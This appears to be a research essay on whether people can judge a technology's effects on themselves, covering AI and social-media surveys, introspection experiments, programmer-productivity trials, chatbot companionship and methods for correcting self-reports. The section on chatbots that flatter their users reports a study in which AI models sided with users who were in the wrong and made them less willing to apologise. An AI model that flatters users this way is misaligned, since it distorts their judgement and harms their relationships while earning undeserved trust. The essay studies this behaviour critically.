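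A user could hold both views consistently if she thinks for herself less often but does it as well as ever. The wording probably matters too. "Has AI improved or worsened your critical thinking?" asks people to judge their ability, which most like to think well of. A statement about growing too dependent describes a habit, which is easier to admit, and some people will agree with almost any statement an interviewer puts to them. So 8% may understate perceived harm and 39% may overstate it. A newspaper could accurately cite the first figure to report that users feel fine or the second to report that they are worried.

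People who watch others use AI are even more pessimistic. In *The AI Challenge* (2026), a survey of 1,057 American college teachers conducted by AAC&U and Elon University in late 2025, 95% said that generative AI would increase students' overreliance on it, and 90% said that it would diminish their critical thinking. Teachers read students' work, so they have evidence that most of the public lacks. But they are most likely to notice AI when a student has used it badly, and the respondents were recruited from two mailing lists, so those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

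The contrast is similar for relationships. In the Elon poll, 69% of adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, reports a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 adults how chatbots were affecting their own relationships. Of all adults, 7% said chatbots hurt their relationships and 6% said they helped. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the 7% comes to roughly one user in seven. Most users said chatbots made no difference. Both results could be right, because the Elon poll asked about the future and Pew asked about the present.

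### Loneliness, as users and outsiders see it

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, is based on a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. The category is broad enough to include people who had only used AI to amuse themselves. Twenty percent of respondents had turned to AI when they felt lonely.

These users were mostly pleased with how AI affected them. After talking to AI, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse (people could say both). Only 7% said their chatbot at times made them feel lonely, and only 6% said it discouraged them from talking with other people. Yet a majority predicted that AI would make society more isolated and lonely.

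Some of them evidently wondered about their own use too, since 20% had asked AI whether it was healthy or dependent. The answers may not have been reliable, because more than a third of the users said that their chatbot agrees with them too much.

A person can tell whether she feels better after a conversation with a chatbot, but it is much harder to tell whether she would have had more friends after two years without it. Answers about feelings afterwards therefore reflect any immediate comfort but would miss a gradual loss of company, whereas the question about society prompts people to think about that loss.

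Outsiders view chatbots less favourably. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. About three in ten were not sure.

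Such figures and users' own reports come mostly from different people, so comparing them doesn't show a self–other gap, though people often treat it as one. In the February survey, only 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, so most of the people answering Kikuchi and colleagues were judging a practice they had never tried. These non-users may be thinking of news stories about extreme cases, while the users may be the people for whom it worked, because those who felt worse had stopped.

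Kikuchi and colleagues provide some evidence that people who already favor AI are more likely to use it. Among adults more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% used chatbots for health information, compared with 21% of those more concerned. Only 5% of these health users called the information unhelpful. Some of that approval probably existed before they started using chatbots this way, though good experiences could also have made them more excited about AI.

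### Thinking oneself a better user than others

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 people in the US about ChatGPT. Respondents expected to benefit from it more than others would, and thought themselves more capable than others of using it critically, ethically and efficiently. Many of them must be wrong, unless the result is explained by the artefacts that affect comparative ratings.

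Chung and colleagues also measured how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT and how much they actually knew. The gap people saw between their own capability and that of others depended on perceived knowledge, not actual knowledge. If people who claimed an advantage usually had one, I would expect better-informed people to claim a larger one. The result suggests that people misjudge themselves, and it is the nearest thing to a test of accuracy in any of these AI surveys. It is still indirect, because someone can know how a language model works and use it carelessly.

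The gap between how people judge themselves and others may also influence what they want governments to do. CITS (2019), a research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a study in which Facebook users thought themselves less susceptible to Facebook's influence than the average user. The larger this difference was, the more they supported regulating Facebook. In Chung and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, by contrast, people who thought themselves much more capable than others were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of teaching people to use the technology well. Perhaps people prefer education to regulation when they think the problem is other users' incompetence rather than a company's manipulation.

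### Surveys that show a smaller gap or the reverse

Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, analysed 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised that they, too, were easily influenced by it. This goes against the usual pattern, but people can admit they are vulnerable and still think others are more so. In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of people in three countries, participants acknowledged their own susceptibility to AI-generated content but still saw other people as more vulnerable.

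People may find it easier to admit being fooled by a fake video than being harmed by a habit. Many have probably seen a convincing fake by now, and believing one reflects little on a person's character or choices.

In *Social robots are good for me, but better for other people*, Liu and Hancock found in two surveys that people tended to see social robots as more beneficial for others than for themselves. If people simply expected better things for themselves, they would tend to say the reverse. But respondents may still be flattering themselves, if they think that robots are for people lonelier than they are.

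The gap is also fairly small when people think about AI as a whole. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. This nine-point gap is far smaller than the 34-point gap among teenagers judging social media, perhaps because people can stop using an app but may find it harder to avoid AI's effects on jobs or the news.

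### Whether heavy users see less harm

If heavy users of AI tend to think they are the exception, they should be the most likely to see harm to others and deny it in themselves. Pew's closest evidence on this is a comparison of age groups.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be bad for them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% | 11 |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% | 9 |
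| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% | 10 |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% | 7 |

Adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are also the most worried about AI, both for society and for themselves. This shows little about whether heavy users are in denial, because a third of under-30s do not use chatbots at all. The 48% of under-30s who expect AI to be bad for society could, for example, be made up of 30 of the 34 non-users in every 100 and only 18 of the 66 users. Users would then be far less worried than non-users.

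Other groups in the same survey show the opposite pattern. Asian adults are the ethnic group most likely to use chatbots (70%) and the only one in which more people expect AI to be good for them than bad, by 41% to 20%. Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Men are more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and are less worried. Someone could cite ethnicity and sex as evidence that using AI makes people complacent, or age as evidence that it makes them worry, but none of these comparisons separates the effects of using AI from other differences between the groups.

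To find out whether heavy users are more likely to see themselves as exceptions, researchers would have to compare them with light users. Some surveys have collected the necessary answers, but the published reports don't make the comparison. A third of the teenagers in Pew's survey said they were on at least one of five platforms almost constantly, but Pew's reports break down the effects teenagers see on themselves by gender and ethnicity, not by how much they use the platforms. Rainie and Husser likewise report that 36% of their companion users talk to chatbots daily, but not whether these daily users feel lonely more or less often than the rest.

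Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* gives separate figures for daily users of AI, who make up 37% of American adults in its data. Of these daily users, 53% said AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 12% said it will make them better. So many daily users see a danger in AI, but the question was about people in general, not about the users themselves. Heavy smokers likewise accept that smoking harms people in general.

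## Whether users can tell what a technology has done to them

Even if pollsters separated heavy users from light ones, the answers would be reliable only if people knew what a technology had done to them. When a pollster asks a woman whether Instagram is harming her, the right answer depends, as it did for Ray and smoking, on how she would be now if she had never used it. She can't remember that alternative, called the counterfactual, because it never happened.

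Many people probably compare their lives now with their lives before they started using a technology. Suppose three women each rated their lives 7 out of 10 when they joined Instagram five years ago, and 6 today.

| | Five years ago | Now | Now, if she had never joined | Effect of Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Sofia | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ruth | 7 | 6 | 5 | +1 |

All three remember the same decline, but only Lena would be right to blame Instagram. Sofia's life would have got worse anyway, and Ruth's would have declined even more without Instagram. Nobody can observe the numbers in the third column for any one person.

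Changes in society make the comparison with the past even less reliable. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites research showing that between 2003 and 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, Americans' average time alone rose from 4.75 to 5.5 hours a day, and their time with friends fell from an hour to 20 minutes. Someone who has seen less of his friends since he began talking to a chatbot might have done so anyway.

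### Reporting causes from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people explain why they felt or acted a certain way, they judge which causes are plausible rather than observe the actual cause in their minds. They base this judgment on theories that most people around them share, but it feels like introspection. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has only asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then checked that the people he most dislikes were absent.

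In one experiment, students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some heard a power saw in the hall outside, some saw a badly focused picture, and the rest had no distraction. After the students rated the film, the experimenter apologised for the conditions and asked whether these had affected their ratings. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but the group's ratings were no lower than those of the students who had no distraction.

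An average can hide effects on individuals, so some of the 55% may have been right, but only if the saw also raised other students' ratings by enough to cancel the loss, which is hard to believe. The apology may have led some students to say what they thought the experimenter expected, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.

People also overlooked causes that did affect them. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

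Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider could guess. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then judged her and said how each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the real effects and with the observers' guesses.

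| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation with real effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good academic results are supposed to count. But the observers were just as accurate, so the readers needed no special access to their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than a guess by an outsider given a general description of the case.

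Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they said people could not report, and that several of their studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application experiment found clear evidence that readers had some access to their reasons. The correlations in the table compare averages for whole groups, so they might not show that one reader knew the spilled coffee had put her off more than it would most people. The critics thought it more useful to ask when people know the causes of their judgments than whether they ever do.

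The surveys of teenagers also do not fit the simplest version of the theory. If teenagers only applied a general belief about social media to themselves, they would report about as much harm to themselves as to their peers, but they report far less. They may also believe that social media are harmless to sensible users and count themselves as sensible, or they may have some knowledge of how social media affect their own lives.

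Nisbett and Wilson studied judgments that people had made seconds or minutes earlier, but people answering a survey about social media have to look back over years. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to fall with time, because people forget the real causes and give stereotyped explanations instead. People can also forget what they used to think. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then said they had held the new opinion a week earlier.

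They also expected people to overlook the effects of things that did not happen. This may matter a great deal for loneliness. A student who spends her evenings with a chatbot may never join the club where she would have met her closest friend, and she would not know what she had missed.

### A month without Facebook

A randomised experiment can supply the comparison that a single user lacks. Participants only have to say how they feel, and the researcher works out the effect by comparing those who gave up the technology with those who kept it.

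For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran such an experiment in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who deactivated Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, became less politically polarised and reported higher wellbeing.

The researchers also measured how much money people would accept to stay off Facebook, an indirect measure of how much they value it. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, this amount fell by 14% after the four weeks. People also continued to use Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

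Participants seem to have learned from a month without Facebook that they had overvalued it, though the break may instead have weakened their habit. They felt better on average without the site, but still wanted most of the money they had originally asked for to stay off it. This may be reasonable, because people may accept feeling slightly worse in order to get news or keep in touch with relatives.

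The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have felt better because they expected a break to do them good. A four-week break also cannot show what ten years of use have done, since someone who lost touch with her friends over those years would not get them all back in a month.

The experiment compares people who leave Facebook with people who stay, while nearly everyone they know is still on it. Whether social media has made you worse off could also be judged against a world in which nobody uses it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that the two comparisons give opposite results for TikTok and Instagram. In experiments with college students, the platforms seemed to benefit users by the standard measure, which assumes everyone else keeps using them. Once the researchers accounted for what people lose by being left out,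 the platforms made users worse off. Large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist.

A student might rate her life 6 out of 10 now, 5 if she alone gave up TikTok, and 7 if nobody had it. So she could truthfully tell one interviewer that TikTok improves her life and another that it has made her life worse.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Working time is much easier to measure than wellbeing, so AI coding tools allow a clearer test of whether people can judge a technology's effect on them. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran such a test in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. Each task was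 randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers predicted the effect of AI beforehand and estimated it again at the end. Economists and machine-learning experts also made predictions.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
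| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken the programmers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. With so few participants, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%, but even at 2% they were wrong to believe that AI had sped them up.

The measured times came mostly from the programmers' own reports of how long each task took, supplemented by screen recordings. Yet the researchers found the same programmers badly wrong about how AI affected those times. A programmer who recorded how long a task took with AI could not see how long it would have taken without it.

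They might have compared their average times with and without AI, but each had only about 15 tasks. Suppose tasks average two hours, with a standard deviation of an hour and a half, and a programmer does eight with AI and eight without. Chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about

1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes.

A 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour task, so even a programmer with a perfect memory could easily have missed it. Becker and colleagues detected it by pooling all 246 tasks and adjusting for how hard each was expected to be.

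The programmers' average estimate stayed close to their forecast, though, and the outside experts made the same mistake. If the programmers had been guessing at random, their errors should have largely cancelled out. Nisbett and Wilson would expect the same error from both groups if they shared a theory that AI saves time and had too little evidence to correct it.

The trial tests whether people can judge the effect of a tool, so it is at most indirect evidence about harm from a habit. Programmers also had less reason to be defensive than heavy smokers do. That makes the result more worrying for surveys, because people can misjudge cause and effect even when they have no bad habit to excuse.

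The slowdown itself is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% among the ten who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% among new recruits. Either figure could be due to chance, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than these estimates suggest.

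The second experiment underestimated the benefit of AI because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from joining.

Any study that asks people to give up a habit could end up with a biased sample. Researchers most need to see how the heaviest users do without the habit, but those users are the least willing to stop. The ones who do agree may benefit less from the technology, or already suspect that it is bad for them.

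When researchers cannot run a good experiment, they have to rely on what people tell them. In another survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value because saving a lot of time can be worth little. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The work went ten times faster, but if the chart was worth only two hours of effort, the researcher would never have made it without AI.

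People may also judge their own work correctly but miss the problems it creates for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 survey in which most programmers felt AI had boosted their work. Records of the same programmers' work showed that time spent reviewing their code had risen steeply. By May 2026, records covering 22,000 programmers showed that individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs and failures had grown several times faster. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so these records do not prove that AI caused the problems. But a programmer who notices that she writes code faster may well miss the extra hours a colleague spends checking it.

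### Chatbots that flatter their users

A chatbot can also change the judgment a person would use to evaluate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too much. They gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post they chose, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

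In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their lives with an AI model. Half talked to a model that took their side, and half to one that did not. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point higher than the second group on a seven-point scale of how much they had been in the right. They were also less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship.

Yet people rated the flattering model higher for quality and trustworthiness and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often called such models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a separate experiment with invented quarrels, some people were told that a reply came from an AI model and others that a person had written it. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

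The experiments had no neutral group. The other model disapproved of the user's actions, so part of the difference may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers also could not know who had been right in the real quarrels, so some participants may have deserved the support. The invented quarrels give firmer evidence of error, because the online forum had judged the user to be at fault in all of them.

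Cheng and colleagues did not report asking participants how the conversation had changed them. Suppose a woman comes away from a conversation with a chatbot surer that her sister was to blame, and thinks the chatbot was fair. If a pollster asks whether chatbots help or harm her relationships, she will probably say they help. She could give this answer after a single conversation, with no habit to defend. If she later loses touch with her sister, she may not think of the chatbot as a cause.

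### Companion chatbots and loneliness

People who use chatbots for company mostly speak well of them. In a survey by Rainie and Husser, 59% said AI gives them the support they need and 51% said it helps when they are stressed, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

But people who use AI companions are also lonelier on average. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a study of Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to artificial characters. Users who chatted more often and shared more personal information reported lower wellbeing.

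Neither result shows that users are wrong to say chatbots help. Suppose that, on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, users average 7 and would average 7.5 without their chatbots, while everyone else averages 4. The users would then be much lonelier than other people, even though the chatbots had made them slightly less lonely. Gallup's researchers say their survey cannot show whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

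Following the same people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the study suggests that talking to a chatbot does not make people less lonely, and the newspaper's headline says it makes them lonelier. The researchers also recorded major life events, which helps because a divorce, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. But they could not record every such influence, and participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

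The Star also describes a study that compared students who texted another student, talked to a chatbot or kept a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the texting group and about 2% in the chatbot group, which did no better than the journal group. A student in the chatbot group could truthfully say that she felt less lonely, but whether the chatbot was good for her depends on what she would have done instead. If she would have texted a classmate, she missed most of the benefit she could have had.

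In Gallup's survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through short videos and posts when they are lonely. They rated it almost as helpful as others rated spending time with people in person. But young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

Scrolling may relieve loneliness only for an hour, while a friendship may also make it less likely to return. If so, young people could judge correctly how they feel after scrolling but still be wrong to treat it as a substitute for friends. The ratings may also overstate how well both methods work, because people probably stop using whatever does not work for them. And lonely people may have fewer close friends because of shyness or a recent move, regardless of what they do online.

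Few studies have compared what users of companion chatbots say about themselves with a separate record of what they do. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study that did so with more than 1,000 users of Character.AI. Fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but people sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the conversations the researchers reviewed. The two figures do not strictly conflict, since a man may open the app for entertainment and end up talking about his divorce. But they suggest that counting only people who say they want a companion would miss many who use a chatbot as one. The comparison does not test whether people know how the chatbots affect them, only whether their stated reasons match their use.

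### Which effects people can report

Some reports were accurate. In the film experiment, most students who watched the badly focused picture correctly said that the poor focus had not affected their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger hits a man in the street, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger.

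Effects that come and go quickly are easier to report because they give people many chances to compare. Suppose scrolling in bed costs a teenager 30 minutes of sleep, and that her sleep otherwise varies from night to night with a standard deviation of an hour. After 30 nights with her phone and 30 without, chance would typically make the two averages differ by about

60 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 15 minutes.

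The phone's effect is twice that size, so she has a fair chance of noticing it. This makes the 45% of teenagers who told Pew that social media hurts their sleep more believable than people reporting a slow change in their character would be. She could still be misled if she picks up the phone mainly on nights when she already can't sleep.

She cannot make the same comparison for loneliness that builds up over five years, because she has lived those years only once and may also have changed schools, moved house and lost a friend during them. Insomniacs have a similar difficulty. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, they blamed their sleeplessness on stress or anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as a hot room or smoking just before bed.

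People can misjudge even effects that appear quickly. The programmers' tasks took about two hours each, yet they misjudged how AI changed their working time because they never saw the same task done both with and without it. A fast benefit can also hide a slow harm, as the calm after each cigarette can hide the gradual damage to a smoker's lungs.

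## Correcting and designing surveys of self-reported harm

Users can overlook a slow harm or blame a technology for trouble it did not cause. Epidemiologists face the same two errors with medical tests, and they have a formula that uses the number of positive results to estimate how many people are ill. The formula also works for surveys if "it harms me" counts as a positive result.

Two figures describe how accurate the answers are. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmed people who report harm, and specificity (Sp) is the share of unharmed people who report none. If h is the true share of harmed users, then

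reported share = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h)

The first part is the harmed people who say so, and the second is the unharmed people who report harm by mistake. Solving for h gives

true share = (reported share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply this formula to results from 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In an earlier study that checked the same test against a more reliable one, its sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity 96.9%, so the corrected figure is 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. Without that false positive, the corrected figure would have been nearly 6%.

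When Rainie and Anderson surveyed AI users, 8% said that AI had worsened their critical thinking. Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of the question they were asked. The table shows three ways 1,000 users could produce the 8% figure.

| Accuracy of the answers | Harmed users | Harmed users who say so | Unharmed users who report harm | All reports of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.98 | 68 | 61 | 19 | 80 |
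| Se = 0.3, Sp = 0.98 | 214 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The true share is about 7% in the first case, 21% in the second and zero in the third, but the poll result is 8% in all three. The formula also needs the sensitivity and specificity, which the poll does not measure. Interviewing more people would only measure the 8% more precisely. If sensitivity were as low as 8% and specificity were 98%, AI could even have harmed every user.

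As long as harmed users are more likely than unharmed ones to report harm, the 8% result means specificity is at least 92%. If it were lower, more than 8% of both groups would report harm. Small changes in specificity matter a lot when harm is uncommon, because most users are unharmed and even a low error rate among them produces many false reports. Where nobody has checked the answers, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values, which for this poll would be wide.

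Checking self-reports of harm requires a separate measure of who is harmed. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared survey answers with diagnostic tests of the same people and found that self-reports substantially understated how common hypertension and lung disease were. There is no comparable test that can show whether AI has made a particular person a worse thinker.

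### When heavy users are less likely to recognise harm

Comparing light users with heavy users can still mislead, because a bad question may distort the two groups' answers unequally. Suppose a habit harms 10% of light users, and 80% of those harmed say so. It harms 30% of heavy users, but only 20% of those harmed say so. If no unharmed user reports harm, 8% of light users and 6% of heavy users will report it. Heavy use would then appear safer than light use, even though the share of users harmed is three times as high.

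This happens whenever sensitivity falls by a larger factor than harm rises. Here harm triples, but sensitivity drops to a quarter. Dividing each reported share by that group's own sensitivity recovers the true figures of 10% and 30%. If the researcher assumed a sensitivity of 50% for everyone, she would get 16% and 12%, which still ranks the groups in the wrong order. Applying the same correction to both groups can change the size of the difference but not its direction, as long as harmed people are more likely than unharmed ones to report harm.

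Poorer Indians may underreport illness in health surveys. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates are typically higher among the poor. Poor people may see doctors less often and so not know what is wrong with them. But the surveys also miss poor people who have already died, which could produce the same pattern even if everyone answered correctly.

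For alcohol, the evidence suggests the opposite. Spanakis, Gribble and colleagues (2022), in *Problem drinking recognition among UK military personnel*, asked 6,400 serving and former members of the armed forces whether they had had any alcohol problems in the last three years. Of those whose AUDIT scores indicated hazardous drinking, 8% said yes, compared with 33% of harmful drinkers and 73% of those who were probably dependent.

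In *Prevalence of at-risk drinking recognition*, Smith, Spanakis and colleagues (2022) combined 17 studies covering 33,349 at-risk drinkers and estimated that 31% recognised a problem. Recognition was 20% in samples of people who drank at hazardous levels or above, 16% at harmful levels or above, and 52% among dependent drinkers.

These figures probably make severe drinkers look more perceptive than they are, because the AUDIT, like SAMHSA's survey, misses severe drinkers who deny everything. Hazardous drinking means a raised risk and may not have caused any problem yet, so many of the 92% who said no may have been right.

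Still, dependent drinkers seem to recognise a problem more often than milder drinkers. In the military survey, problem drinkers who had been in trouble with the police had about three times the odds of recognising a problem as those who had not. Heavy chatbot use rarely leads to anything as obvious as an arrest, so sensitivity might fall with use there even though it rises for alcohol, but this needs to be checked.

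Reported harm can also fall as use rises because harmed heavy users have quit. If the remaining users all answer correctly, the formula gives the right share for current users, but not for everyone who took up the habit. Heavy users may also know about the harm but refuse to admit it. Sensitivity is then low and the formula works as before, but the remedy is different. An anonymous questionnaire may get the truth from a man who hides his drinking from his employer, but not from a man who hasn't noticed that it is hurting him.

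### Asking better questions

One easy improvement is to ask about specific events instead of asking respondents for an overall judgement. Ilies (2003), in *Reported incidence rates of work-related sexual harassment in the United States*, reviewed 55 samples with more than 86,000 respondents. On average, 58% of women reported behaviour at work that could be harassment, but only 24% reported having experienced sexual harassment. A list of events reminds people of things that one general question might not bring to mind, and they do not have to decide whether an event was bad enough to count as harassment.

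When a survey lists specific consequences, the researcher, rather than the user, decides whether they amount to harm. *Problem Recognition as A Discrete Concept for Change Processes* points out that drinkers may notice bad consequences but think the benefits outweigh them, and that they may be right to reject the label "problem drinker". A long list therefore tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity. If a habit harms 10% of users, a general question with 30% sensitivity and 98% specificity would report harm in about 5% of users, while a list with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity would report it in about 32%. The list would catch far more of the harmed users, but its estimate of how many there are would be further from the true 10%.

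Smith and colleagues also found that answers varied with the wording of the question. About 29% of at-risk drinkers said they had a drinking problem, 18% saw a need for help and 59% were ready to change. But these figures came from different studies, and most of the studies on readiness to change had selected people by how much they drank, so those studies probably included many milder drinkers.

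Pollsters often ask people how something has changed them. Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* why the answers can be misleading. In a 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Many of them probably meant that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock use the term response substitution for answering a question about change with an overall opinion. When the researchers let people state that opinion first, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. A woman who enjoys Instagram may likewise say that it does her no harm when she means that she likes it.

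Graham and Coppock recommend splitting the question in two. People first give their opinion, then say what it would have been if they had not known the information, and the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. To test this method, they showed the information to a random part of their sample to measure its actual average effect. One test used an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator. The table gives changes in support on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

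| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about change | 87% said "less likely" to support him | 57% said "no change" |
| Two-step question | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment | +0.02 | −2.01 |

The direct question suggests that Cornish lost support mainly among Democrats, when he actually lost it among Republicans. The two-step question gives roughly the right result, though it understates the Republicans' reaction and shows a reaction among Democrats that the experiment did not. Graham and Coppock ran ten such tests and analysed the two parties separately, which gave 20 cases. The direct question gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of them and the two-step question in 3. The two-step estimates differed significantly from the experiment in 6.

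A survey of chatbot users could ask "How lonely are you, from 0 to 10?" and then "How lonely would you be now if you had never used a chatbot?" This adds only one question. But in these tests, people were judging the effect of something they had just read. Long-term users would need the version for people who already knew the information, and Graham and Coppock had no experiment to check that version against. The programmers who wrongly thought AI had made them faster would probably have made the same mistake when answering two questions. The format shows more clearly what people believe about an effect, but the belief can still be wrong.

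Surveys that compare users with other people can ask a random half of respondents about themselves and the other half about people like them, as Weinstein, Marcus and Moser did with smokers in *Smokers’ unrealistic optimism about their risk*. Because each person answers only one of the questions, nobody can adjust one answer to fit the other. But splitting the sample makes the comparison less precise. With 1,000 respondents in two halves, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six percentage points. The split also can't show how many people expect less harm to themselves than to others like them.

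### Looking beyond the user's own answer

A researcher can also ask a relative or friend, but their answer is imperfect too. Suppose a user's answer has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98%, and his wife's has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. If their errors are independent and the researcher counts harm whenever either of them reports it, sensitivity rises to 72%, but specificity falls to about 88%. If the habit harms 10% of users, the researcher would count about 18% as harmed, and most of those would be unharmed.

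The evidence for interviewing a second person about a user's harm is thin, since Pew did not check whether parents or teenagers were right about social media. The extra interview adds to the cost and may require the user's consent. In surveys of loneliness, the loneliest users may have nobody for researchers to interview.

Usage logs solve a different problem by identifying heavy users more accurately than people's own estimates do. Suppose again that a habit harms 10% of light users and 30% of heavy users, and that everyone reports harm correctly. If 30% of the people in each group belong in the other, 16% of those classed as light users and 24% of those classed as heavy users will report harm, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 8. Logs would restore the full difference, but they contain no information about harm. They also miss use on other devices, and people who agree to share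 them may have less to hide than those who refuse.

A survey that follows people from the time they take up a habit, and keeps interviewing those who quit, includes the people that a survey of current users misses. In the earlier example, a habit harmed 300 of the 1,000 people who took it up, but only 18% of those still using it. If the panel kept everyone, the estimate would be the true 30%. If half of the 320 people who quit the habit also left the panel, and those it had harmed were as likely to leave as the rest, the estimate would be 25%.

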